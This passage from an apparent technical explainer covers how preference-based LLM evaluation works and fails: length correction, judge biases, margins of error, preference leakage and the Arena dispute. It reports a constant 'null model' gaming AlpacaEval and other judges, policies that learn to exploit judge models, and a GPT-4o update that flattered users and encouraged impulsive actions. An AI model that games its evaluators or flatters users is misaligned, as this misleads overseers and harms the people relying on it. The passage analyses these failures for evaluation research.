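Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of d over the prompts. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdict, and tanh makes each further increase in length matter less. In the last term, γ_x is how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects this model's chances.

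The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(θ + ψ · γ_x) over the prompts, which leaves out the regression's length term. Suppose θ is −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 1 and the difficulty term ψ · γ_x is zero. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the full regression predicts a 59% chance that the model wins. Without the length term, the predicted chance is 40%.

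The difficulty values come from an earlier fit to all the models, and the other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. The per-model fit also shrinks the length coefficient φ slightly towards zero. Otherwise a developer could shorten a model's answers to the prompts it handles badly, and the regression would attribute those losses to length.

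Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives some of the win rates.

| Model | Ordinary, concise | Ordinary, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
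| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The length correction worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. But the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 points to 12 for Claude 2.1, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues report that variation fell from 25% to 10%, but they measured it relative to the scores, most of which the correction had raised. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

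Some of the remaining movement may be legitimate, because a concise answer can leave out something useful. The regression can't separate a judge's bias towards length from a real advantage of longer answers, so it removes some of both. The correction still raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

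Arena uses a similar correction for its human votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, adjusted for answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The correction has to suit the task, so in August 2025 Arena left it out of the default leaderboard for web search, where style affected votes differently.

### Scoring answers without an opponent

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each worth a number of points. For the question about cooked rice, an expert might give 5 points for saying three or four days, 3 for advising the user to cool the rice quickly, and −6 for saying that rice is safe as long as it smells fine. An answer that gives only the right time scores 5 of the 8 available points, or 62.5%. An answer that makes all three statements scores 2 of 8, or 25%, although it contains more correct advice.

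HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a judge model checks which ones each answer meets. The score doesn't depend on comparison with another model's answer, so results from different years are comparable if the rubrics and the judge model stay the same. But the score doesn't reflect any strengths of an answer that the criteria leave out.

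A program can check whether an answer meets some requirements, such as a word count, a format or a required phrase. IFEval, from 2023, uses prompts that contain instructions of this kind. Evaluators can report the share of instructions followed or the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. A model that follows both instructions on one prompt and one of two on another scores 75% by the first measure and 50% by the second. IFBench, from 2025, added 58 new kinds of constraint because models had become good at IFEval's kinds without learning to follow unfamiliar ones.

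Program checks take little effort and are repeatable, but an email can contain the required ten placeholders and still be useless. They also measure different strengths from public votes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, opens with results on tasks that are easier to check, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Arena added the model to its text leaderboard that month, but in November no OpenAI model was among the top 15.

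Researchers studying training methods often judge answers with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues did, because it makes evaluating hundreds of checkpoints practical. They either average the gold scores or count how often the policy's answer outscores an opponent's.

### How much of a difference is noise

A win rate from a sample of prompts has a margin of error. With n independent prompts, no ties and a true win rate p, the 95% interval extends about

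1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

either way. At a win rate of 50% on 500 prompts, this is 1.96 · √(0.25 / 500) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. The table gives the margin for other sample sizes and converts it to the Arena scale.

| Prompts | Margin at a 50% win rate | Margin in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 69 |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 31 |
| 750 (Arena-Hard 2.0) | 3.6 points | 25 |
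| 1,000 (Arena's minimum) | 3.1 points | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 7 |

It would therefore take about 10,000 direct votes between the top two models of November 2026 to be fairly sure that their seven-point gap was real.

These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Ten answers to each of 50 prompts give less information than one answer to each of 500. Counting ties as half a win narrows the interval, to 3.7 points if 30% of the 500 comparisons are ties. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities, which usually vary less than plain wins and losses, so its margin is somewhat smaller too.

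Ranking two models by their win rates against the same baseline widens the margin of error, since both win rates contain error. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is 6.2 percentage points with 500 prompts each. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces this margin, because some of the error is common to both win rates and cancels in the difference.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts such a ranking needs. They call a prompt informative if the two models' results against the baseline differ, since only those prompts help to separate the models. If one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a standard one-sided test needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In their data, even the best baseline made only 61% of prompts informative, so the test would need 1,012 prompts in total. Arena-Hard has 750,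 which is too few to detect that difference but enough if one model does better on 60% of the informative prompts, which requires at most 341 prompts in total.

Arena publishes intervals for its ratings. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the leaderboard's code, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on a set of votes from 2025, with a rating of 1,079 and a 95% interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Only one model's interval was entirely above o3's, and only the last of the ten models shown had an interval entirely below it, so o3 could have ranked anywhere from second to ninth. Arena now reports this range, called the rank spread, next to each model's position.

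### Choices that change the score

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem singles out win rate, but evaluators still have to choose the prompts and the opponent, and decide how to sample the answers and count ties. Changing any of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The prompt set determines how much each skill counts. If a model wins 60% of comparisons on technical prompts and 40% on creative writing, its overall win rate is 53.3% with 500 technical and 250 creative prompts, as in Arena-Hard. With the prompt counts reversed, it would be 46.7%.

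How ties are counted can matter as much. A model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 55% if ties count as half a win, 57% if evaluators discard them, and 40% if only outright wins count.

The sampling temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have 69%, 26% and 5% at 0.7. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given total. *RainbowPO* (2024) evaluated its models on AlpacaEval with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1. At that top-p, the model always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 10%. The win rate therefore measures the quality of something close to the model's single most likely answer, and people who use the model at a higher temperature may see better or worse answers.

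The choice of baseline affects even the order of the models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of their 22 models as the baseline in turn and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all possible match-ups. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, as the baseline and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the two rankings disagreed on the order of 5 of the 231 pairs of models. With o3, the strongest model, as the baseline, they disagreed on 21, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts and those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. A very weak baseline causes the same problem by losing to every other model on many prompts.

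Agreement with people was much lower. The ranking based on o3 ordered about 78 of the 231 pairs differently from Arena's human votes. Qwen3 32B, the baseline that best matched those votes, still gave a different order for about 48. A good baseline corrects only part of the disagreement, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of judge model mattered about as much as the choice of baseline.

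A baseline also becomes less useful as models improve. AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, was a top model when Dubois and colleagues used it, but the same version ranked 284th on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Strong current models should beat it on most prompts, so few prompts are left on which their results could differ.

### When the results go round in a circle

Rankings can also depend on the baseline because pairwise results may be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. This can happen even with a perfectly consistent judge. In the invented example below, higher numbers mean better answers.

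| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A beats C on two of the three prompts, C beats B on two, and B beats A on two. With A as the baseline, B looks best, with a win rate of 67%, and C worst, with 33%. With C as the baseline, A looks best and B worst. Bradley-Terry can't represent this cycle, so it would give all three models the same rating and predict even match-ups, although each pair split two to one.

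Judge models also introduce inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues checked judges' verdicts on individual AlpacaEval prompts for non-transitive results, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo gave non-transitive results on 8.5% of prompts when it judged three closely matched models, and on 4.0% when the three models clearly differed in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21 to 23% of prompts, regardless of how closely matched the models were. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, caused some of this inconsistency.

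Averaging cancelled out most of these inconsistencies. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders, though a few appeared when it saw each pair in only one random order. The sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent enough that the ranking changed depending on which model was the baseline.

Their remedy was a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. This raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, but adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes 19 match-ups instead of one. They also designed a tournament that needs only about five, by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, much like a binary search.

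## How far can judgements of generated answers be trusted?

Zhang and Ranganath argue for win rate on the assumption that each judgement reflects people's true preferences. In practice, the judge is either a language model with its own biases or a person who may miss errors. Win rate is therefore also a proxy for quality, and a model can raise it without writing better answers.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. A judge that is equally likely to get either model's wins wrong makes the two models look more alike than they are, but the better one usually stays ahead. Errors that mostly favour the worse model can put it ahead, and judging more answers won't correct this.

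### Repeatable judges with a position bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest recent test of judge models in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges made by nine companies. The judges compared answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has chat answers that human experts compared, JudgeBench has pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has the chosen and rejected answers described earlier.

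To measure position bias, the researchers showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. The bias score is how far the share of choices for one position is from one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Some newer judges also had a noticeable bias, such as GPT-5.4 at 0.083.

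The two most biased judges were also highly repeatable. When they judged the same pairs again, the reliability of their verdicts was 0.988 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, where 1 is perfect. An evaluator who checked only repeatability would have rated both highly, even though a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable.

Evaluators can largely cancel position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders, so that neither model benefits from its position. Biases towards length and style are harder to remove, because a model that writes long answers with many bullet points does so on most prompts, and a judge biased towards such answers will consistently favour it.

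### Why studies disagree about length

Studies of older judges, such as Dubois and colleagues' 2024 work on AlpacaEval, found that the length of answers strongly affected the verdicts. Norman and colleagues report that this problem has almost disappeared. On MT-Bench, none of their 21 judges had a correlation above 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, got very different results from five judges that Norman and colleagues had also tested. He built pairs in which neither answer was better, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Some pairs contained a short answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. Others contained the same text with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

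| Judge | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Length score (Soumik) | Style score (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

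Style was the largest bias for every judge except Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger. Soumik also measured position bias, which was at most 0.04 for every judge, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clear position bias in the other study.

The judge models are the same, so these differences are more likely to come from the tests than from progress in the models. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, and a clear difference in quality can outweigh a mild preference for long answers. In Soumik's pairs, length was meant to be the only difference, so even a mild preference could decide the verdict. His position test made bias less likely to show, because it used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Two different answers of similar quality leave more room for position to matter.

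The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. With the 2,391 comparisons in their version of MT-Bench, two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance. Because people often prefer the longer answer, a judge that agrees with them should have a higher correlation than that. Norman and colleagues don't explain why all 21 values are so low, so the values are weak evidence that length bias has gone.

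Soumik used only 50 padded pairs, so the slight preference for shorter answers in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Another language model wrote the padding, which may not resemble the extra material in ordinary long answers. Content also affected the judges' choices, since they chose the complete answer 88 to 100% of the time when the shorter one was cut off partway.

A preference for formatting could be reasonable if formatted answers are easier to read. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the style pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human figure is imprecise because there were so few pairs, but the highest judge rates are too far above it for readability to be a likely explanation.

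Another way to measure these biases is to start with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote such pairs so that a misleading feature favoured the worse answer. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | All 12 biases | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
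|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |

These results suggest that length bias has shrunk since GPT-3.5-Turbo but still affects some much stronger judges. The last two columns show that the percentages overstate the bias of the better judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed almost as many verdicts from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong, so much of its 10.2% may be instability rather than length bias. Its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points over the 4,504 pairs, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by 22.

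Better judging procedures can help on some benchmarks but not others. Soumik raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% by asking it to reason through a list of criteria, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and recording a tie when the two verdicts differed. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer is superficially appealing, using both orders and the tie rule without the criteria lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every pair in LLMBar has a clearly better answer, so each tie replaced a verdict that might have been correct.

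### High win rates for useless answers

The biases above arise without anyone trying to exploit them, but judges can also be exploited deliberately. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, when the best verified model had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

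The constant answer exploited a weakness in how the judge processed the comparison, and it worked without access to the benchmarks' prompts. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the cheating at once. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so we can't infer from these scores how easily someone could fool a current judge. But they prove that worthless answers can get a very high win rate, even after correcting for length.

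A policy trained on a judge's verdicts could also learn to exploit that judge without any intent to cheat. This would be over-optimisation with a judge model in place of a reward model.

### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often train a model on answers that a stronger model wrote. If the stronger model or a related one then acts as the judge, it may favour the trained model's answers because their style resembles its own. Models are related in this sense if one descends from the other or both belong to the same family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect and distinguished it from the better-known tendency of judges to prefer their own answers.

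In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions of these student models without instruction training, because that training might already have included answers from other models. The teachers then judged the students' answers against each other.

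The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same two students, where each judge is the teacher of one student. For each student, we calculate the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates. The leakage score is the average of these percentages over both students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, the average for each student is 50%, so the leakage score is 20%.

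| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The highest score, 27.9%, is what we would see with two equally good students if each teacher gave its own student 64% of the wins and the other student 36%. An effect of that size would decide most comparisons between good models. Leakage was greater in smaller students and in students whose training data contained a larger share of the teacher's answers.

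The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama show only that the two judges agree, not that they are fair. They may agree because they have the same preferences. If both gave the GPT-4o student 60%, the score would be zero even if people considered the students equal. All the high scores involve Gemini, so the results could reflect a difference between Gemini's preferences and those of the other two models.

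Preference leakage is hard to rule out because companies rarely disclose which models wrote their training data. Using several judges from different families helps only if their preferences differ. Research on training methods has a similar weakness when the gold judge is related to the judges under test, as in the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues.

### Human raters miss confident errors

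Researchers usually treat human verdicts as the standard that judge models should match. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined that standard by asking one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria seemed important, and another group to mark specific errors. They then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

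Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt had much less influence. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, because refusals are obvious and facts take work to check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

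The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored them below the proper answer more than 97% of the time, so the raters weren't simply careless. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression of an answer apparently affected how they judged its specific qualities.

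In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in a cautious or an assertive tone. The researchers checked some of the answers carefully themselves and compared the errors they found with those the crowdworkers had marked.

| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
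| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the true error rates for the three tones may not differ much. The gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' figures for assertive answers is far too large to be chance. However, the researchers weren't independent experts, and they knew what effect they were looking for.

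The raters' overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Training on such scores could therefore teach a model to sound more certain. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in this experiment that they describe as trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data. It sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. They call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways.

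These models are from 2023, and newer ones probably make fewer factual errors on such tasks. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, so it isn't clear that today's raters miss a smaller share of them.

### The dispute over Arena

Public voting reduces dependence on any one group of raters, but companies can still influence the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million Arena votes and accused the site of favouring a few large companies. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to publish. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena.

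Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. With 1,000 votes, a rating near the middle of the scale has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such ratings is on average about two standard errors, or 22 points, above the true value. That is more than the difference between first and fifth place in November 2026.

Arena replied that the real effect was much smaller. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. A simple calculation for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points, so Arena's estimate is plausible. Arena also pointed out that a graph suggesting gains of over 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

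New votes correct for a variant that won by luck, but not for one that won because voters like its tone or formatting, since later voters will probably like them too. Arena considers it legitimate to use the site to find the variant people prefer. Whether doing so produces a better model depends on how closely votes track quality, which is the question here.

The other main charge was that Arena data helped Google and OpenAI train for the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that each had received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a judge model instead of human votes. The objection is fair. The experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but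 it doesn't measure the effect on human votes.

The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models. Arena criticised a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from whether models that release only their weights count as open. The paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for weights-only models, a total of 38.6%.

Arena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena denied giving anyone special treatment, and said its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

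### When users preferred a worse model

Real users can also prefer a model that serves them worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

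OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and side-by-side preferences (a form of win rate). Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user data. The release process included no test specifically for sycophancy.

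User approval had also influenced the training, because the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its developer forum, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

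This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it didn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of changes to memory and training data. The failure of the evaluation is therefore clearer than the cause of the model's behaviour. People can enjoy a flattering answer and be worse off for having followed it. A vote taken straight after the answer records only the enjoyment, so collecting more votes of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. The expert testers noticed something because they used the model at length and compared its behaviour with what OpenAI had intended.

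### Accuracy on labelled pairs returns

Researchers usually test a judge model by having it compare pairs of recorded answers and counting how often its choices match known labels. This is the same calculation as reward model accuracy and has the same weakness. A judge can score well on the recorded pairs and still make errors that matter on the answers it will be used to judge.

Even the agreement figures need care. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues agreed with the experts on 79 to 85% of pairs. The researchers recommend Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for lucky guesses:

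κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The judges' kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the drop from percentage agreement to kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That correction would turn Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.77, but its reported kappa is 0.51. Ties are a likely reason for the rest of the gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them.

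A judge's rank also depends on the test. By the published scores, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum shift as 14. The judges' MT-Bench scores are so close together that some movement is unavoidable, but Llama's fall is too large to be explained that way. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Matching experts' preferences between chat answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell which answer is correct.

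A judge model can agree with people on most individual answers and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose people compare systems A and B on 1,000 prompts and prefer A on 550 of them. If B formats its answers heavily and the judge tends to choose B when the two answers are close, the judge may prefer B overall.

| | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 420 | 130 | 550 |
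| People prefer B | 20 | 430 | 450 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 850 prompts, or 85%, which would match the best judges on MT-Bench. Yet it gives A a win rate of 44% when the true figure is 55%, so it ranks the worse system first. The reason is that 130 of its 150 errors favour B. In general,

judge's win rate for A = true win rate for A + share of errors that favour A − share of errors that favour B

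which here is 55% + 2% − 13% = 44%.

Suppose another judge also makes 150 errors, but 82 favour B and 68 favour A. This judge gives A a win rate of 53.6% and ranks the systems correctly. Both judges have an accuracy of 85% and a kappa of 0.70, so we can't tell from either figure which judge to trust. When the true win rate is 55%, accuracy alone guarantees the right order only if it is above 95%.

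A much less accurate judge can still rank the systems correctly if its errors are balanced. One that misjudges 40% of each system's wins would give A an expected win rate of 51%. Evaluators would need about 9,600 prompts to distinguish this from an even match. With the biased judge, adding prompts would only make them more confident in the wrong ranking.

The example is invented, but judges with nearly equal accuracy do differ in this way. Zhou and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models that ranked 83.0% and 83.1% of the original pairs correctly. After the researchers added misleading features, one got 11.4% of its previously correct pairs wrong and the other 23.3%.

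Agreement on model rankings can also look much better than agreement on individual answers, as it did in the study by Frick and colleagues. Models that differ greatly in quality are easy to rank, so a high correlation across a wide range of models is little evidence that a judge can order two models of similar quality. Developers usually need a judge that can do this when they compare versions of one model.

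Evaluators can check for one-sided errors by collecting human verdicts on a sample of answers from both systems. In the example, a random sample of 200 prompts would contain about 26 errors in favour of B and 4 in favour of A. The estimated bias would be 11 percentage points, give or take 5, which is enough to show that the judge favours B. A's corrected win rate would be about 55%, but the margin of about six points would be too wide to establish that A is better. Raters' mistakes can also distort the check. If raters missed confident errors in B's answers, a judge that correctly penalised those errors would appear to be biased against B.

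## Which mistakes follow from relying on one metric?

A developer choosing among checkpoints from the same training run can pick a different one depending on the metric. In this invented example, DPO starts from a fine-tuned model whose answers average 210 tokens, and 9% of them contain a factual error. The developer saves four checkpoints, samples each one's answers to 500 prompts, and has a judge compare them with the starting model's answers.

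| Checkpoint | Implicit reward accuracy | Win rate over the starting model | Mean answer length | KL divergence | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 220 tokens | 3 nats | 8% |
| 2 | 64% | 61% | 240 tokens | 8 nats | 9% |
| 3 | 68% | 64% | 390 tokens | 19 nats | 15% |
| 4 | 72% | 55% | 430 tokens | 41 nats | 21% |

Checkpoint 2 has the highest win rate of the checkpoints that make no more factual errors than the starting model, although it doesn't have the best score in any single column. The next table compares the other choices with checkpoint 2.

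| Choice | Metric that leads to it | Wins per 100 prompts | Answers with errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | Fewest errors, lowest KL divergence or shortest answers | 5 fewer | 1 fewer |
| Checkpoint 3 | Highest win rate | 3 more | 6 more |
| Checkpoint 4 | Highest accuracy | 6 fewer | 12 more |

Checkpoint 4 wins less often than checkpoint 2 and makes more errors, so choosing by accuracy is clearly a mistake here. Checkpoint 3 is a closer call. Its three-point lead in win rate could be due to chance, because the margin of error with 500 prompts is about six points. Its six-point increase in errors, give or take four points, is probably real. Checkpoint 3's answers are also over 60% longer, so a judge's bias towards length may explain part of its win rate.

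KL divergence and length are poor criteria on their own because the model that training has changed least scores best on them. They are more useful for interpreting the other columns.

### Stopping at the highest accuracy in the log

In logs from TRL, Hugging Face's training library, "rewards/accuracies" is the implicit reward accuracy on recorded pairs. A tiny lead counts as much as a large one, and TRL samples no new answers to compute it.

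Other values in the training log help to interpret the accuracy. Suppose β is 0.1, "rewards/chosen" is −2.5 and "rewards/rejected" is −6.0. Dividing by β shows that log-probability fell by an average of 25 nats for chosen responses and 60 for rejected ones. Accuracy could be 100% even though a chosen response that lost 25 nats is now about 72 billion times less likely.

Developers should check how their software scales these numbers before converting them. In the sample log from Thinking Machines, the average rewards of the winners and losers differ by 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of that. The software may have multiplied the margin by a β of 0.1 one time too many.

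Stopping at the lowest validation loss isn't reliable either. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and β. The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those that did best on benchmarks. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), higher validation losses went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse checkpoint. The paper argues that developers can't monitor win rate during training, but they can save checkpoints and sample answers from them.

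Some researchers still select checkpoints by accuracy. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) selects them by a length-normalised version of implicit reward accuracy on held-out pairs. The method trains on several datasets in turn, and each selected checkpoint becomes the starting point and reference model for the next stage. If a checkpoint ranks pairs well but writes worse answers, the problem carries over into every later stage.

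You also can't detect a difference between training and use from a log. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, one version of the model was trained without a special prompt that it received in deployment. Its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Sampling answers with the deployment prompt would have exposed the problem before release.

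A sudden fall in accuracy on freshly generated pairs can be a sign that a policy has lost diversity, which accuracy on a fixed dataset would not show. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), on-policy DPO eventually produced only a few near-identical answers, so the winner and loser in each new pair barely differed and accuracy collapsed.

### Comparing algorithms on pairs that only one trained on

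Accuracy on a preference dataset favours policies trained on that dataset, such as the offline policies in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Holding out some pairs for testing doesn't remove the advantage, because those pairs come from the same prompts, answer sources and labelling process. A fairer comparison gives every policy the same new prompts and uses a judge that none of them trained on.

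*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, September 2026), a study of advertising videos, is a useful test of how much we can conclude from an accuracy figure. It describes a ByteDance system that makes advertisements for TikTok. A model chooses editing strategies, such as replacing the music or generating new clips, and then writes a draft that other tools turn into a video.

To collect preferences, the researchers showed users 12 videos for each product at random and used a video's click rate only after it had at least 1,000 views. They labeled the output behind the video with the highest click rate the winner and the output behind the one with the lowest the loser. Average accuracy on held-out pairs was 50.18% for the fine-tuned model and 57.41% after DPO training on these pairs.

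DPO's 57.41% is implicit reward accuracy, while the fine-tuned model's 50.18% is likelihood ranking accuracy. The fine-tuned model is DPO's reference model, so it has no implicit reward accuracy, and the proper baseline for the DPO figure is the 50% expected from guessing. Using that baseline barely changes the gain, but only because the fine-tuned model's likelihood score happened to be close to 50%.

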